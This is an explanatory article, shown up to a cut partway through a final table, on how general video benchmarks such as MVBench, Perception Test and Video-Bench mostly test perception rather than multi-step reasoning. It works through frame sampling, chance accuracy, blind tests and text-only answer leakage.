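# Why general video benchmarks mainly measure perception rather than multi-step reasoning

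## What video benchmarks are and what perception and reasoning mean

A video benchmark is a fixed set of clips and questions that researchers use to measure how well video-language models understand video. These AI models take video frames and text as input and answer in text. Some benchmarks cover one subject, such as road accidents or colonoscopy. General benchmarks such as MVBench, Perception Test and Video-Bench include many kinds of questions about short clips, and people usually quote a single score from them, the share of questions a model answered correctly.

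Earlier video datasets mostly tested one task each, such as naming the action in a clip or writing a caption for it. Researchers then built question-answering datasets from that material. *MMBench-Video* (Fang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) traces two popular ones, MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, to video retrieval collections, and a third, ActivityNet-QA, to an action recognition dataset. Answers in the first two are a single word. Around 2023, as language models that could take in images and video improved, researchers wanted broader tests. Pătrăucean, Smaira and colleagues (2023) filmed new videos for *Perception Test* because datasets like Kinetics, a standard action recognition collection, each covered only a narrow part of perception. Li, Wang and colleagues turned image questions into video questions for *MVBench* because most tests for these models still used static images. Benchmarks have multiplied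 since, and *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted 605 from the past five years.

Critics think scores on general video benchmarks show less than they seem to. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *MMR-V*, wrote that existing tests mostly require a model to find the frames a question mentions and perceive a few frames next to them. *PerceptionComp* (2026) says that questions in MVBench and Perception Test rarely require combining evidence from different moments. Both teams were introducing a harder benchmark, so they had a reason to find fault with the existing ones. Their criticism is also hard to pin down because "perception" and "reasoning" mean different things in different papers.

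### How a clip becomes a score

For example, a 24-second clip from a fixed camera might show a man in a yellow apron standing at a kitchen counter. He waves to someone out of shot, then sneezes. Two identical opaque jars are in front of him. He fills the left one from a packet marked "salt" and the right one from a packet marked "sugar", and puts the lids on. He slides the jars past each other so that they swap places. Then he takes a spoonful from the jar now on the right and stirs it into a cup of tea.

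A benchmark item pairs a clip like this with a question and, usually, a short list of options. The question might be "What did the man stir into the tea?", with the options (A) sugar, (B) salt, (C) flour, (D) cocoa and (E) cinnamon. The four wrong options are called distractors. Software compares the model's choice with the answer key. To identify that choice, Song and colleagues, for example, look first for an option letter in the model's reply, then for a line that states an answer, then for the wording of one of the options.

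Some benchmarks let the model answer freely instead of choosing from options. Another language model then usually judges whether, for example, "table salt" matches "salt". Fang and colleagues have GPT-4 grade each answer from 0 to 3. The choice of judge can greatly affect the score. In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) gave two judges the same MSVD-QA answers, which Llama 3 70B had produced from the question text alone. GPT-3.5 marked 29.1% correct, while Llama 3 70B, grading its own answers, marked 51.9% correct. Li and colleagues chose multiple choice for MVBench partly to avoid this sort of bias.

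Most systems give the model a limited number of still frames instead of the whole video. The frames are commonly evenly spaced, so the gap between them is roughly the length of the clip divided by the number of frames. For the kitchen clip, 24 frames means one per second, while 8 frames means one every three seconds. If the man needs only two seconds to slide the jars, the whole swap can fall between two of those 8 frames. The jars look the same before and after, so the model could not then work out the right answer by reasoning.

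How much sampling loses depends on the clips. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) considers a case where 24 frames are sampled from real videos of at most 40 seconds, so the widest gap between frames is 40/24, or about 1.67 seconds. The relevant actions last at least one second, and the shortest could fall between two frames, so the researchers checked the exact frame times. All 10,023 of their questions kept at least one frame showing the relevant evidence. One frame is enough to show that an action happened, but following an object takes more. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) state that a viewer can be sure which identical object is which only if the largest movement between consecutive frames, d, is less than half the smallest distance between any two objects, Δ (that is, 2d < Δ). They made each swap in their videos last two seconds so that a model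 taking one frame per second would get at least two frames of it.

Frame limits also differ between models on the same benchmark. *VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models. The Gemini models received the full video with sound, while GPT-5.6-Sol received one frame per second up to 96 frames, and Qwen3-VL one per second up to 384. Differences in the models' scores may therefore be partly due to differences in their input.

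### What a score of 50% is worth

A model that knows nothing will still get some multiple-choice questions right. Chance accuracy is the score to expect from random guessing. For a question with n options and one right answer it is

chance accuracy = 1 / n

which gives 50% for two options, 33.3% for three, 25% for four and 20% for five. Where the number of options varies, the chance accuracy of the whole benchmark is the average of 1/n over its questions. Cores and colleagues put it at 27.3% for MVBench.

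A score of 50% is 16.7 points above chance when questions have three options and 30 points above chance when they have five. If a system knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/n, where n is the number of options. Under this model, a system that scores 50% knows 25% of the answers with three options, 37.5% with five, and none with two.

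A model can score above chance without using the video. If the wording of a five-option question lets it rule out two of the four distractors, it guesses among three options, and its expected accuracy rises from 20% to 33.3%. If the answer key is uneven, a model that always picks the most common answer will also beat 1/n. Chance accuracy is therefore the lowest sensible baseline, and it is often too low.

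### Three questions about the same clip

Perception means recognising what a clip shows, such as an object, an action, a position or a direction of movement. The question "What colour is the man's apron?" tests perception, and almost any frame is enough to answer it. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), which deals with still images, gives a working list of perception errors: mistaking an object's identity, attributes or relative position, miscounting, and misreading text.

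*Which came first, the wave or the sneeze?* Here one frame is not enough. Fang and colleagues call a question "temporal indispensable" if a model cannot answer it correctly from any random frame, and this one qualifies. It calls for temporal understanding, the use of the order or timing of events. But there is very little to work out. Anyone who watched the first few seconds just knows. Direction of movement is an even clearer case, since it takes at least two frames and yet Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Which Way Did It Move?*, call it a "basic perceptual primitive". (That doesn't make it easy for machines: most of the models they tested scored near chance on it.)

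To answer *What did the man stir into the tea?*, a viewer has to combine three events. The packet shows that salt went into the left jar, that jar is then moved to the right, and the spoon goes into the right-hand jar, so the answer is salt. No single moment shows this, and a viewer who misses the move will say sugar. This is multi-step reasoning, which means reaching an answer through intermediate conclusions, each depending on earlier ones or on separate pieces of evidence. *PerceptionComp* distinguishes two ways to build such questions. In a sequential question, later steps depend on what earlier ones established, as with the jars. In a conjunctive question, several conditions describe one target, and all of them are needed to identify it.

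A wrong answer to the third question is hard to diagnose. A model would answer "sugar" if it missed the slide and then reasoned perfectly, or if it recognised everything but failed to combine the information.

Researchers look for shortcuts, ways to the right answer that do not use the ability a benchmark claims to test, by taking something away from the model. Four such checks recur:

- The blind test gives the model the question and options without the video; it would probably guess sugar, which is wrong here but would have been right if the man had made his tea in the usual way.
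- The single-frame test gives it one still image, which is plenty for the apron and useless for the wave and the sneeze.
- The shuffle test gives it the usual frames in random order, so that it receives a wave and a sneeze with nothing to say which came first.
- The caption test replaces the frames with written descriptions made without sight of the question, which would very likely mention a man in a yellow apron and might well leave out the wording on a packet.

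A model can sometimes work out the original order of shuffled frames from what they show. If the man had sneezed after filling the jars, for example, one frame would show the packets still full and the other would show the lids on. So if shuffling doesn't lower a model's score, that can mean either that order was irrelevant or that the model could rebuild it.

### Where perception stops

Researchers disagree about where perception ends and reasoning begins, for example in tasks with hidden objects. In the shell game, someone puts a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles them, and the viewer has to say where the ball ended up. *CATER* (2019), an early synthetic dataset with a similar task, says that finding the hidden object takes "long range reasoning". *Hopper* (2021) uses the same task, and its full title includes "Multi-hop Transformer for Spatiotemporal Reasoning". *MET-Bench*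 (2025) describes the shell game as hidden-state tracking. Pătrăucean and colleagues classify their cups game under physics, as a test of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, while Liu and Lee consider it low-level perception.

Papers also disagree more broadly about what counts as reasoning. Meng and colleagues classify object tracking as reasoning and counting as perception, whereas *PerceptionComp* lists following the same object across shots as a perceptual skill. Zhu and colleagues use "reasoning" in another sense that includes interpreting hidden meaning in a scene, such as a room number 7 that stands for good luck. Making that connection takes cultural knowledge, but arguably only one step.

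Liu and Lee's own theory complicates their label. They proved that tracking five or more identical objects is NC¹-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as following chess pieces through a list of moves, a task most people would call reasoning. If a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer (the usual design for these models) with a fixed number of layers cannot track such objects through videos of arbitrary length unless it writes out intermediate steps. If the objects look different, the problem reduces to finding the one with the right appearance. The proof does not cover the ordinary game with three cups, which may allow shortcuts.

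Whether following the cup counts as perception or reasoning may depend on how the solver does it. A person can watch the right cup with little thought, but a model that receives one frame per second may have to list the swaps and combine them. A benchmark records only the final cup chosen, so its score can't be used to distinguish the two methods. This dispute affects the tea question less. Even if following the jars counts as perception, the solver still has to connect them with the label on the packet and the dip of the spoon, which come from other moments.

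### Two claims that often get merged

"This benchmark does not need time" and "this benchmark does not need reasoning" are independent criticisms, though they sound alike. A fourth question shows the difference. Suppose both packets carry a price and a weight, one frame shows them clearly, and the question is which packet is cheaper per gram. That frame contains all the information needed, but answering still requires dividing each price by its weight and comparing the results.

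| Question | Needs more than one frame? | Needs several steps? |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the apron? | No | No |
| Which came first, the wave or the sneeze? | Yes | No |
| Which packet is cheaper per gram? | No | Yes |
| What did the man stir into the tea? | Yes | Yes |

The literature tends to conflate perception and reasoning. Li and colleagues turn "Is the man on the stage?" into "What direction is the man moving?" and say that such converted questions require "reasoning on the whole video". The new question does require information from across time, but it belongs in the second row of the table. Cores and colleagues, who criticize popular benchmarks, conflate the two in a similar way. They give models single frames and shuffled frames, find that scores hold up well, and conclude that these benchmarks don't require much "temporal reasoning". Their experiments test whether the benchmarks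 require temporal information much more than whether they require reasoning.

Song and colleagues sorted 115 benchmarks by what most of their questions require, placing 18 in a temporal group and 32 in a reasoning and knowledge group. In one version of their analysis, they applied the shuffle test only to the temporal group, since the others were never claimed to test order. They also dropped the blind test for the reasoning and knowledge group, because a model may fairly use its own knowledge to answer those questions.

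A question's difficulty is separate from whether it tests perception or reasoning. In Meng and colleagues' benchmark, 216 of the 500 questions need only one frame, yet the best model answered only 24.8% of the whole set correctly. Many of the questions depend on small objects or brief details, so a low score may reflect weak perception rather than weak reasoning.

The four checks can therefore settle only part of the complaint against general benchmarks. A large drop under shuffling shows that order matters, but the wave-and-sneeze question would also produce that drop, and it requires no chain of inference. To find out whether a benchmark needs several steps, someone has to read the questions and count the steps each one takes, or see whether models do better when they work through the steps before answering.

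## What the questions in MVBench, Perception Test and Video-Bench ask for

The steps needed to answer a question can be divided into observations, which are things a viewer has to recognise in the clip, and inferences, which are conclusions that no part of the clip shows. The tea question takes three observations (the filling, the swap and the spoon) and two inferences (where the salt ended up, and what went into the tea). These counts are partly a matter of judgement, and two careful readers could easily differ by one, but they are good enough to distinguish a question that can be answered at a glance from one that takes five steps.

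### MVBench

Li and colleagues started from nine kinds of question in existing image benchmarks: action, object, position, count, scene, pose, attribute, character (written text) and cognition. They then adapted each kind to cover something that happens over time. Counting chairs, for example, became counting how often someone performs an action, or how many objects move. Asking what is on a table became three tasks: identifying whether a certain object is present during an event, which object a person handled, and where a hidden object ends up. This gave 20 tasks with 200 questions each, or 4,000 in all.

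They filmed nothing themselves. The clips and the correct answers come from 11 public datasets. For 12 of the tasks, the team could take over questions that the datasets already contained. For the other eight, ChatGPT wrote a question for each clip from the definition of the task, and the team built most of the answer options from templates. In the action antonym task, for instance, the options are the real action, its opposite and "not sure". (Critics have since found flaws in some of MVBench's options.)

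This way of building a benchmark limits how many reasoning steps a question can require. A typical annotation in such datasets is a label, such as "person sitting on a couch", perhaps with a start and end time. A question about what happened or when can be written from that label, but a question that requires a chain of inferences can't, because nobody recorded the chain. Seven of the eight tasks with newly written questions concern what happens in the clip, when it happens or in which direction something moves. The exception is egocentric navigation, where the solver chooses the next move for an agent following an instruction. Most of the questions that require longer chains already existed in the source datasets.

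The team's filters had a similar effect. Li and colleagues kept mostly clips of 5 to 35 seconds and dropped very long ones because their contexts were too complicated to evaluate. From CLEVRER, a dataset of computer-generated clips in which simple objects move and collide, they removed questions that needed more than ten conditions to describe an event. They did make questions from another dataset, STAR, harder by randomly shifting the start or end of the clip so that the relevant event was harder to find.

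Going by the definitions and the sample question that the team printed for each task, the 20 tasks fall roughly into four groups:

| What an answer requires | Tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an action, object, scene or state | Fine-grained action, unexpected action, object interaction, scene transition, state change, fine-grained pose | 1,200 |
| Recognising something along with its timing, order or direction | Action sequence, action antonym, object existence, moving direction, action localization, moving attribute, character order | 1,400 |
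| Keeping a running count or position | Action count, moving count, object shuffle | 600 |
| Concluding something the clip does not show | Action prediction, egocentric navigation, episodic reasoning, counterfactual inference | 800 |

Some placements are debatable. For example, fine-grained pose could move down a row, because telling "sit down" from "stand up" depends on the direction of movement.

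Some questions take fewer steps than the name of the task suggests. In the scene transition sample, the solver has to choose how the scenes change, and the options are reception desk to conference room, kitchen to dining area, server room to control centre, and classroom to library. No place appears twice. Whichever option is right, a viewer who recognises either of its two places has the answer, so the question takes one observation and no inference. A state change question, "Is the lighting device on at any point?", is similar when the answer is yes, since one frame of a lit lamp is enough. (If the answer is no, the viewer has to check the whole clip.)

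"What happened after the person took the food?" is an action sequence question. To answer it, the viewer has to see the person take the food, see what happens next, and know the order of the two events, but doesn't have to infer anything further. The options are eating medicine, tidying a blanket, putting down a cup and taking a box. If only one of these happens in the clip, the viewer can answer without knowing the order.

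Object shuffle is a stronger candidate for a test of reasoning. It is the shell game again, except that the solver must give the object's final position from the player's point of view. With three swaps, a solver who works through them as a list needs four observations (the hiding place and each swap) and three inferences (the object's position after each swap). A solver who keeps watching the cup that hides the object makes none of those inferences. Both may need one more inference, though, because if the camera faces the player, the player's left is the viewer's right. With three cups, the first from the left on screen is then the third from the left for the player.

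The counterfactual questions, which come from CLEVRER, are probably the best examples of multi-step reasoning in MVBench. One of them is "Which of the following will happen if the cylinder is removed?", and each option names two objects that might collide. The solver has to observe how the objects move and which of them the cylinder hits, then work out where those objects would have gone without the hit and whether the named pair would collide. One option therefore requires at least two observations and two inferences, and the other options may require the same steps.

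Li and colleagues class counterfactual inference, egocentric navigation and episodic reasoning as cognition. Navigation and episodic questions can take far fewer steps than counterfactual ones. In the navigation sample, the instruction is "Go left through the door", and the solver has to make one observation (where the door is) and one inference (the next move). An episodic question about a television series is "Why did Castle dress like a fairy when he was speaking to Emily?" The options include winning her trust and having lost a bet. The solver has to infer a motive, which could take one inference or several, depending on how much of the plot the clip contains.

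On this reading, five of the 20 tasks plausibly require several steps, or at least an inference about something the clip does not show: object shuffle and the four tasks in the bottom row. They make up a quarter of the score. Chance accuracy on those five tasks averages 26.8%, so a model that answered everything else correctly and guessed at random on them would score

(15 × 100% + 5 × 26.8%) / 20 ≈ 82%

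Results for individual tasks are more informative, but they can mislead too. VideoChat2, a model that Li and colleagues released with the benchmark, scored 65.5% on counterfactual inference, well above its overall 51.1%, but only 23% on moving direction, slightly below chance. A model that could reason about hypothetical collisions should also be able to tell which way a sphere is moving, so the gap more likely comes from differences in training. VideoChat2's training data included more than 80,000 CLEVRER examples, whereas ChatGPT wrote the moving direction questions specially for MVBench. The team attributed the model's weak results on position, count and character to a lack of similar training tasks.

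In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced parts of VideoChat2 one at a time. A better visual encoder, the part that turns frames into input for the language model, raised the MVBench score from 45.3% to 51.1%. Using a language model with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion raised it only from 51.1% to 51.4%. They concluded that MVBench "relies predominantly on the visual encoder". The experiment compared language models from one early family, and the larger one may not have reasoned much better than the smaller one. Still, if most questions required long chains of inference, the language model would probably have mattered more.

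MVBench's emphasis on perception is consistent with its designers' stated aim. They set out to test temporal understanding with tasks "ranging from perception to cognition", and only three of the 20 tasks are labelled as cognition. The problem arises when other researchers use the score as evidence of reasoning. *VAPOR* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way to make these models faster and more accurate, describes MVBench as a test of temporal understanding but also lists it as one of four "video reasoning" benchmarks. The method raised one model's MVBench score from 62.8% to 63.2%, and this gain counts towards an average for video reasoning, even though it could have come entirely from questions that require only one observation.

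### Perception Test

A fifth of MVBench uses clips from Perception Test, in the object shuffle, action count, state change and character order tasks. The two benchmarks therefore don't provide fully independent evidence about a model.

For Perception Test, Pătrăucean and colleagues wanted videos of situations that are hard to find online, such as someone tying shoelaces incorrectly. They wrote 37 scripts, each with two to five variations, and about 100 people in different countries filmed them with ordinary household items. At least a dozen people filmed each variation. This produced 11,609 clips averaging 23 seconds, most showing activities on a tabletop.

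The researchers also wrote the multiple-choice questions. There are only 132 different questions, but each applies to many clips, which gives 38,060 question-clip pairs. The same question with the same three options can have a different right answer in each variation, so the answer is harder to guess from the text alone.

The scripts also include actions and objects meant to mislead. Someone making tea might clap their hands, hit the kettle with a spoon or pretend to pour from an empty kettle, and there might be a shoe on the table. A model that answers from what usually happens will get such clips wrong. Pătrăucean and colleagues say the irrelevant actions test whether a model understands how actions cause one another. They may do so to some extent, since the model has to judge whether clapping helps to make the tea. But mostly these distractions force a model to look carefully, and noticing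 that a kettle is empty takes a single observation.

The questions cover four skill areas, and one question can count towards several of them:

- Memory includes listing objects in the order they went into a backpack, and spotting what changed on a table while the camera looked away.
- Abstraction includes counting events, matching letters by colour and finding the object that breaks a pattern.
- Physics includes hidden objects, collisions and whether a stack of objects will stay up.
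- Semantics includes recognising actions and places, and judging whether someone completed a task correctly.

These areas describe subject matter. A separate label gives the type of reasoning, and each question has exactly one:

| Type | What the question concerns | Different questions | Question-clip pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What is there or what happened | 106 | 31,536 | 82.9% |
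| Explanatory | Why or how something happened | 14 | 4,513 | 11.9% |
| Predictive | What will happen next | 7 | 1,278 | 3.4% |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened otherwise | 5 | 733 | 1.9% |

A model that answered every descriptive question correctly and guessed among three options on the rest would score 88.6%. People in a small trial of the test averaged 91.4%.

These types don't indicate how many steps a question takes, so the 83% can include questions that need reasoning. Some situations in the scripts take a single glance, such as deciding whether a sheet of paper is lined or plain. Others require a short chain of reasoning even though the question is plainly worded. In one script, a person puts a bookmark in a book and then puts either that book or another one in a backpack, and the question is where the bookmark is at the end. The solver needs three observations (the bookmark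 goes into a book, a book goes into the backpack, and it is or isn't the same book) and one inference, that the bookmark moves with its book. The problem is similar to the one with the jars of salt and sugar.

Another script comes from developmental psychology. Two identical glasses hold the same amount of water, and someone pours some or all of the water from one into a taller or wider glass. To say how much water the third glass holds, the solver has to notice that the first two started with equal amounts and how much the person poured, and then infer that the glass's shape doesn't change the amount.

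The longest chain of reasoning among the published examples is in a word puzzle. Someone shows several objects to the camera, some more than once, and the solver has to pick the statement that refers to the second distinct object. Suppose the person shows a spoon, the spoon again and then a candle. The solver has to recognise the object each time, which takes three observations, and then make three inferences: the spoon is a repeat, the candle is the second distinct object, and a statement about, say, wax refers to the candle. The last inference needs general knowledge.

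One of the counterfactual questions is easier than it sounds. A person writes some letters, and the solver has to say what their order would have been if the person had written them in reverse. This takes one inference, because the solver only has to see the letters and reverse their order. Even so, Pătrăucean and colleagues found that Flamingo, an early video-language model, often chose the order the person had actually used. On counterfactual questions and a few physics skills, the models they tested did worse than random guessing.

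The human trial gives some idea of how much thought the questions take. Thirty people each answered 42 questions in a median time of 30 minutes, or about 43 seconds per question. The average clip takes up 23 of those seconds, which leaves about 20 for reading the question and choosing an answer. Most mistakes happened because the camera's position made the clip hard to judge or because people missed details near the start. The short answering time and the types of mistakes are consistent with a test of perception, but they don't rule out short inferences, because people probably solve something like the bookmark problem almost instantly.

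Pătrăucean and colleagues say that Perception Test evaluates both "perception and reasoning skills", and 26 of its 132 questions ask for explanations, predictions or imagined alternatives. They also modelled it partly on screening tests that clinicians use to check human perception, and named it accordingly. Saying that it mainly measures perception is therefore hardly a criticism. The distinction matters mostly when someone quotes the overall score as a measure of reasoning.

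### Video-Bench

Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had a broader aim with *Video-Bench* (a later benchmark for AI-generated video has the same name). They argued that a good video-language model should see and understand its surroundings, but also have common sense and help people make decisions. They arranged ten tasks in three levels.

Their lowest level, "video-exclusive understanding", contains questions a viewer can answer from the clip alone. Many come from MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA, TGIF-QA and ActivityNet-QA. Software generated the questions in the first two from short captions. Such a question, for example what a man is slicing, usually takes one observation to answer. Other tasks at this level are summarising cooking videos, spotting abnormal events in surveillance footage and counting people in a crowd. Counting a crowd takes many observations and is easy to get wrong, but it needs no inference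 beyond adding up.

The middle level of Video-Bench requires prior knowledge, with questions about television series, music videos and basketball games. Recognising a singer or player and recalling a fact about them goes beyond perception but takes only two steps, and a model that lacks the fact can't make up for it by reasoning longer.

The top level, "comprehension and decision-making", comes closest to requiring multi-step reasoning. One task uses SQA3D, a dataset of questions about indoor scenes. The solver reads a description of where they are standing and which way they are facing, then has to find that position in the scene and mentally rotate the layout to work out what is around them. The other two tasks cover questions from driving licence exams and choices about what a driver should do. Suppose a traffic light turns amber as a car nears a junction with another car close behind.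 The driver has to notice the light, the distance to the junction and the car behind, recall the rule about amber lights, and make at least two inferences to decide whether stopping is safe.

However, a driving question like that may not need much of the video, because a single late frame could show the light, the junction and the car behind in a mirror. The question would then be like the one about which packet is cheaper per gram, which takes several steps but doesn't require information from more than one moment.

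Video-Bench's three levels mainly reflect what the solver needs besides the clip, which is nothing at the first level, background knowledge at the second, and the ability to choose an action at the third. They do not reflect the number of steps, since a question that needs prior knowledge can take fewer steps than one about the clip alone. The overall score combines all three levels, so anyone interested in decision-making has to look at the scores for those tasks separately.

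### The capability labels in Video-Index

Sorting tasks by their sample questions can mislead, because the samples may not be typical. Song and colleagues labelled questions more systematically. They sampled 300 questions from each of 115 benchmarks, or took every question if there were fewer than 300, and kept the proportions of the subtasks. They used 18 categories, of which nine cover perception, four cover temporal abilities, three cover spatial and physical abilities, and two cover reasoning and knowledge. Most questions in MVBench and in Perception Test fell under perception, so both benchmarks were put in the perception group, along with 43 others. The audit did not cover Video-Bench.

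This grouping agrees with a reading of the questions, and it goes a little further for MVBench, which Li and colleagues designed around temporal understanding but which is not in the temporal group. Part of the reason may be how Song and colleagues define their categories. They count fine-grained action as perception, for instance, so a question about which of several similar actions a person performs can count as perception even if the viewer has to watch the movement to answer it.

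The procedure has other limitations. A sample of 300 questions contains about 15 from each MVBench task. A sample of the same size from Perception Test would contain only about six counterfactual questions if it matched the benchmark's overall mix. More importantly, the procedure puts each benchmark in a single group, even if a large minority of its questions belong in other groups. An AI agent also assigned the task labels in the larger pool of questions that the team went on to screen, and it may have made mistakes.

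The perception group also includes benchmarks built to require several pieces of evidence, such as *PerceptionComp*, which has sequential and conjunctive questions, and HERBench, whose full title describes it as a benchmark for "multi-evidence integration". The perception label therefore indicates what kind of ability most questions call on but not how many steps they take, so on its own it is weak evidence that MVBench and Perception Test lack multi-step questions. The task definitions and the counts of question types are better evidence.

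Song and colleagues also sorted wrong answers by the ability that seemed to have failed, with quite different results. On MVBench, reasoning accounted for 38% of 55 classified errors and perception for 25%. On Perception Test, the figures were 55% and 32% of 47 errors. This is compatible with most questions testing recognition, because if a model gets most of those right, the smaller number that require an inference will make up much of what it still gets wrong. However, the samples are small, and AI models classified the errors, based on the wrong answer and the reasoning that came with it.

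## Tests that hide the video

Counting the steps in a question shows how a careful viewer would answer it, but a model may reach the answer another way. The blind test withholds the video to check for the most extreme case, in which the model doesn't need the video at all.

A score well above chance shows that something in the text helped, but not what it was. The model may have used everyday knowledge, noticed a badly written option, or seen the question and its answer during training. For this reason, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), who ran blind tests on six benchmarks in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, declined to call any of the results memorisation. A good blind score also doesn't prove that the model ignores the video when it has it. A model that guesses "sugar" for the tea question might well read "salt" on the packet when it can see the clip.

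A score at chance is ambiguous too. A blind model can only guess the colour of the man's apron because the text contains no clue, but the question takes only a glance at the video to answer. A benchmark made entirely of such questions would pass the blind test but measure only perception. The test can show that part of a score may reflect neither perception nor reasoning about the clip, but not whether the rest reflects perception or reasoning.

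### Text-only scores on MVBench

Cores and colleagues ran the blind test on MVBench in 2024 with five models that are now long out of date. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest at 38.2%, against 27.3% by chance, and the other four scored between 34.8% and 38.1%. With the video, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60.5%.

Turning the earlier formula for guessing around gives the share of questions, k, that a model effectively knows when its score is s and chance accuracy is c:

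k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, this is (38.2 − 27.3) / (100 − 27.3), or about 15%. The real share of questions that leak clues is probably higher, because a question whose clue rules out only one wrong option counts as only a fraction of a known answer.

The leak was very uneven. On four of the 20 tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 62.3% without seeing anything:

| Task | Chance | Text only | With video |
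|---|---|---|---|
| Action count | 33.3% | 49.0% | 41.2% |
| Unexpected action | 25.0% | 68.0% | 82.4% |
| Action antonym | 33.3% | 85.5% | 64.5% |
| Episodic reasoning | 20.0% | 49.0% | 66.8% |

(The four text-only scores actually average 62.9%, but the difference is too small to matter.) The overall figures imply that the model scored about 32% on the other 16 tasks, where chance is about 27%. Nearly two thirds of its advantage over chance without the video therefore came from four of the 20 tasks. Episodic reasoning is also one of the five MVBench tasks that plausibly require inference, so the leak affects the part of the benchmark most likely to test reasoning.

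Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on action count and action antonym without the video than with it. Subtracting the blind score from the normal score is therefore an unreliable way to measure the video's contribution, which for action antonym would come out as minus 21 points. Presumably the model relied on the wording when it had no video, but switched to relying on the frames when it had them, and misread them.

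Cores and colleagues also argue that models rely on the text even when the video is available. On these four tasks, they found 85.3% agreement between the correct answers Tarsier-34B gave with and without video. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model got 67.4% of these questions right with video, so the two sets of correct answers would overlap a lot even if they were unrelated.

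### How the text gives answers away

Language models wrote some of the distractors. By Cores and colleagues' count, ChatGPT played a large part in producing the questions and answers for 11 of the 20 tasks. Some distractors make no sense, such as "remove something into something" in the action antonym task. Another option in that task, "not sure", is never right, so a model that ignores it will score 50% by guessing between the other two. To score 85.5%, the model has to recognise the real action from the wording in about 71% of the questions and guess on the rest, since 0.71 + 0.29/2 ≈ 0.855.

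In the unexpected action task, some answers repeat the question. If a question asks what is funny about a dog and only one option mentions a dog, a model can find the answer by matching words. In another example, one option mostly paraphrases the question.

Piercy and colleagues measured how well this sort of matching works without a model. They wrote five simple rules, such as choosing the option that shares the most words with the question, the longest option, or the one least like the others. On each of their six benchmarks, the best rule beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. They picked the best rule for each benchmark after seeing the results, so choosing a rule in advance would give somewhat lower scores.

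Even a well-written question may let a model rely on its knowledge of television instead of the video. One question that Cores and colleagues examined has an option that lists characters from the medical drama *House*. A person who had never heard of the show would have to watch the clip, but a language model trained on text about the show can recognise the names without watching.

The action count task shows what an unbalanced answer key can do. "3" is the right answer to 90 of its 200 questions, while "9" is right only once. Always saying "3" therefore scores

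90 / 200 = 45%

which is well above the 33.3% expected from chance. It also beats Gemini 1.5 Pro (41.2%) and GPT-4o (43.5%) with the video, and falls only three questions short of Tarsier-34B (46.5%). GPT-4o had no access to the answer key, but when it answered blind it said "3" for 88 of the 200 questions and scored 44.0%. So a model that scores 45% on this task may be counting moderately well, or it may not be counting at all.

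These faults are avoidable, and Cores and colleagues used fixed question templates to avoid them in their own benchmark, TVBench. Perception Test's questions are also much harder to answer without the video than those in MVBench's worst tasks. Piercy and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 454 multiple-choice questions from the 2025 edition. It scored 37.8% without the video and 82.6% with it, where chance is 31.6%. Its margin over chance without the video was the smallest of the six benchmarks. On EgoSchema, which uses first-person videos, the same model scored 47.6% without the video, where chance is 20%. Replacing the video with a black screen gave almost the same results as leaving it out.

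This is likely because the same question in the original Perception Test can have different right answers for different clips. By the formula above, only about 9% of the answers in the 2025 set can be worked out from the text alone. Guessing from the text therefore explains little of a high score on Perception Test, so the argument that the benchmark mainly measures perception has to rest on the content of its questions.

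### Better models, higher blind scores

A blind score depends on the model as much as on the benchmark. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, tested seven models on three benchmarks: VideoMME, which is general, and VideoMMMU and MMVU, which concentrate on expert and college-level subjects. The designers of VideoMME had tried to remove questions that a leading model of the time could answer blind. Later models can answer many of those that remained:

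| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-4o, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0% | 47.0% | 58.2% | 44% |
| VideoMMMU | 9.8% | 38.6% | 61.1% | 57% |
| MMVU | 19.8% | 46.6% | 63.4% | 54% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40–60% of the questions in these benchmarks from text alone, but that figure includes lucky guesses. The last column uses the formula for k to correct for them, and the same correction lowers GPT-5-mini's text-only score on VideoMME from 45.2% to 27%. The problem is still serious after the correction, especially with the strongest model.

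They sorted the text-answerable questions into four types, with examples from a training set called Video-R1-260K:

- *Textual cues.* Asked how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, a model can pick "It becomes more colorful" from the meaning of "decorate".
- *External knowledge.* A person descending a cliff probably relies on a rope.
- *Elimination.* If someone is pouring cooking oil and the options are the sink, the floor, the counter and the wok, only the wok makes sense.
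- *Imagined content.* Asked what a cat is doing, a model pictures a typical cat and says that it is grooming itself, which happens to be right.

The cat example is only a good guess, and another clip of a cat would make it wrong. Elimination is more relevant to the dispute about reasoning because a model that rules out the sink, the floor and the counter reaches its answer through several intermediate conclusions, none of which come from the video. A benchmark can therefore reward multi-step reasoning without testing whether a model can reason about what it sees.

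External knowledge was the most common type on VideoMMMU and MMVU. Both benchmarks are designed to test specialist knowledge, so this is less of a problem for them than it would be for a benchmark presented as testing only what happens in the clip.

Zhang and colleagues also subtract blind scores from normal scores and find that this "visual gain" often stays flat or shrinks as models improve. This is partly because a higher blind score leaves less room for gain. A model that scores 47% blind can gain up to 53 points from the video, while one that scores 58% can gain at most 42, so a shrinking gain doesn't necessarily mean that the better model is worse at perceiving the video.

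They then tested whether text-answerable questions do harm in training. GPT-5-mini tried all 263,071 questions in Video-R1-260K, about half of which concern still images, without seeing any pictures or video. The researchers kept the 69.1% that it got wrong and used them to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and training favours the better ones. These are the average scores on the three benchmarks with 64 frames per video:

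| Model | All questions | Questions GPT-5-mini could not answer blind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 57.2% | 46.3% |
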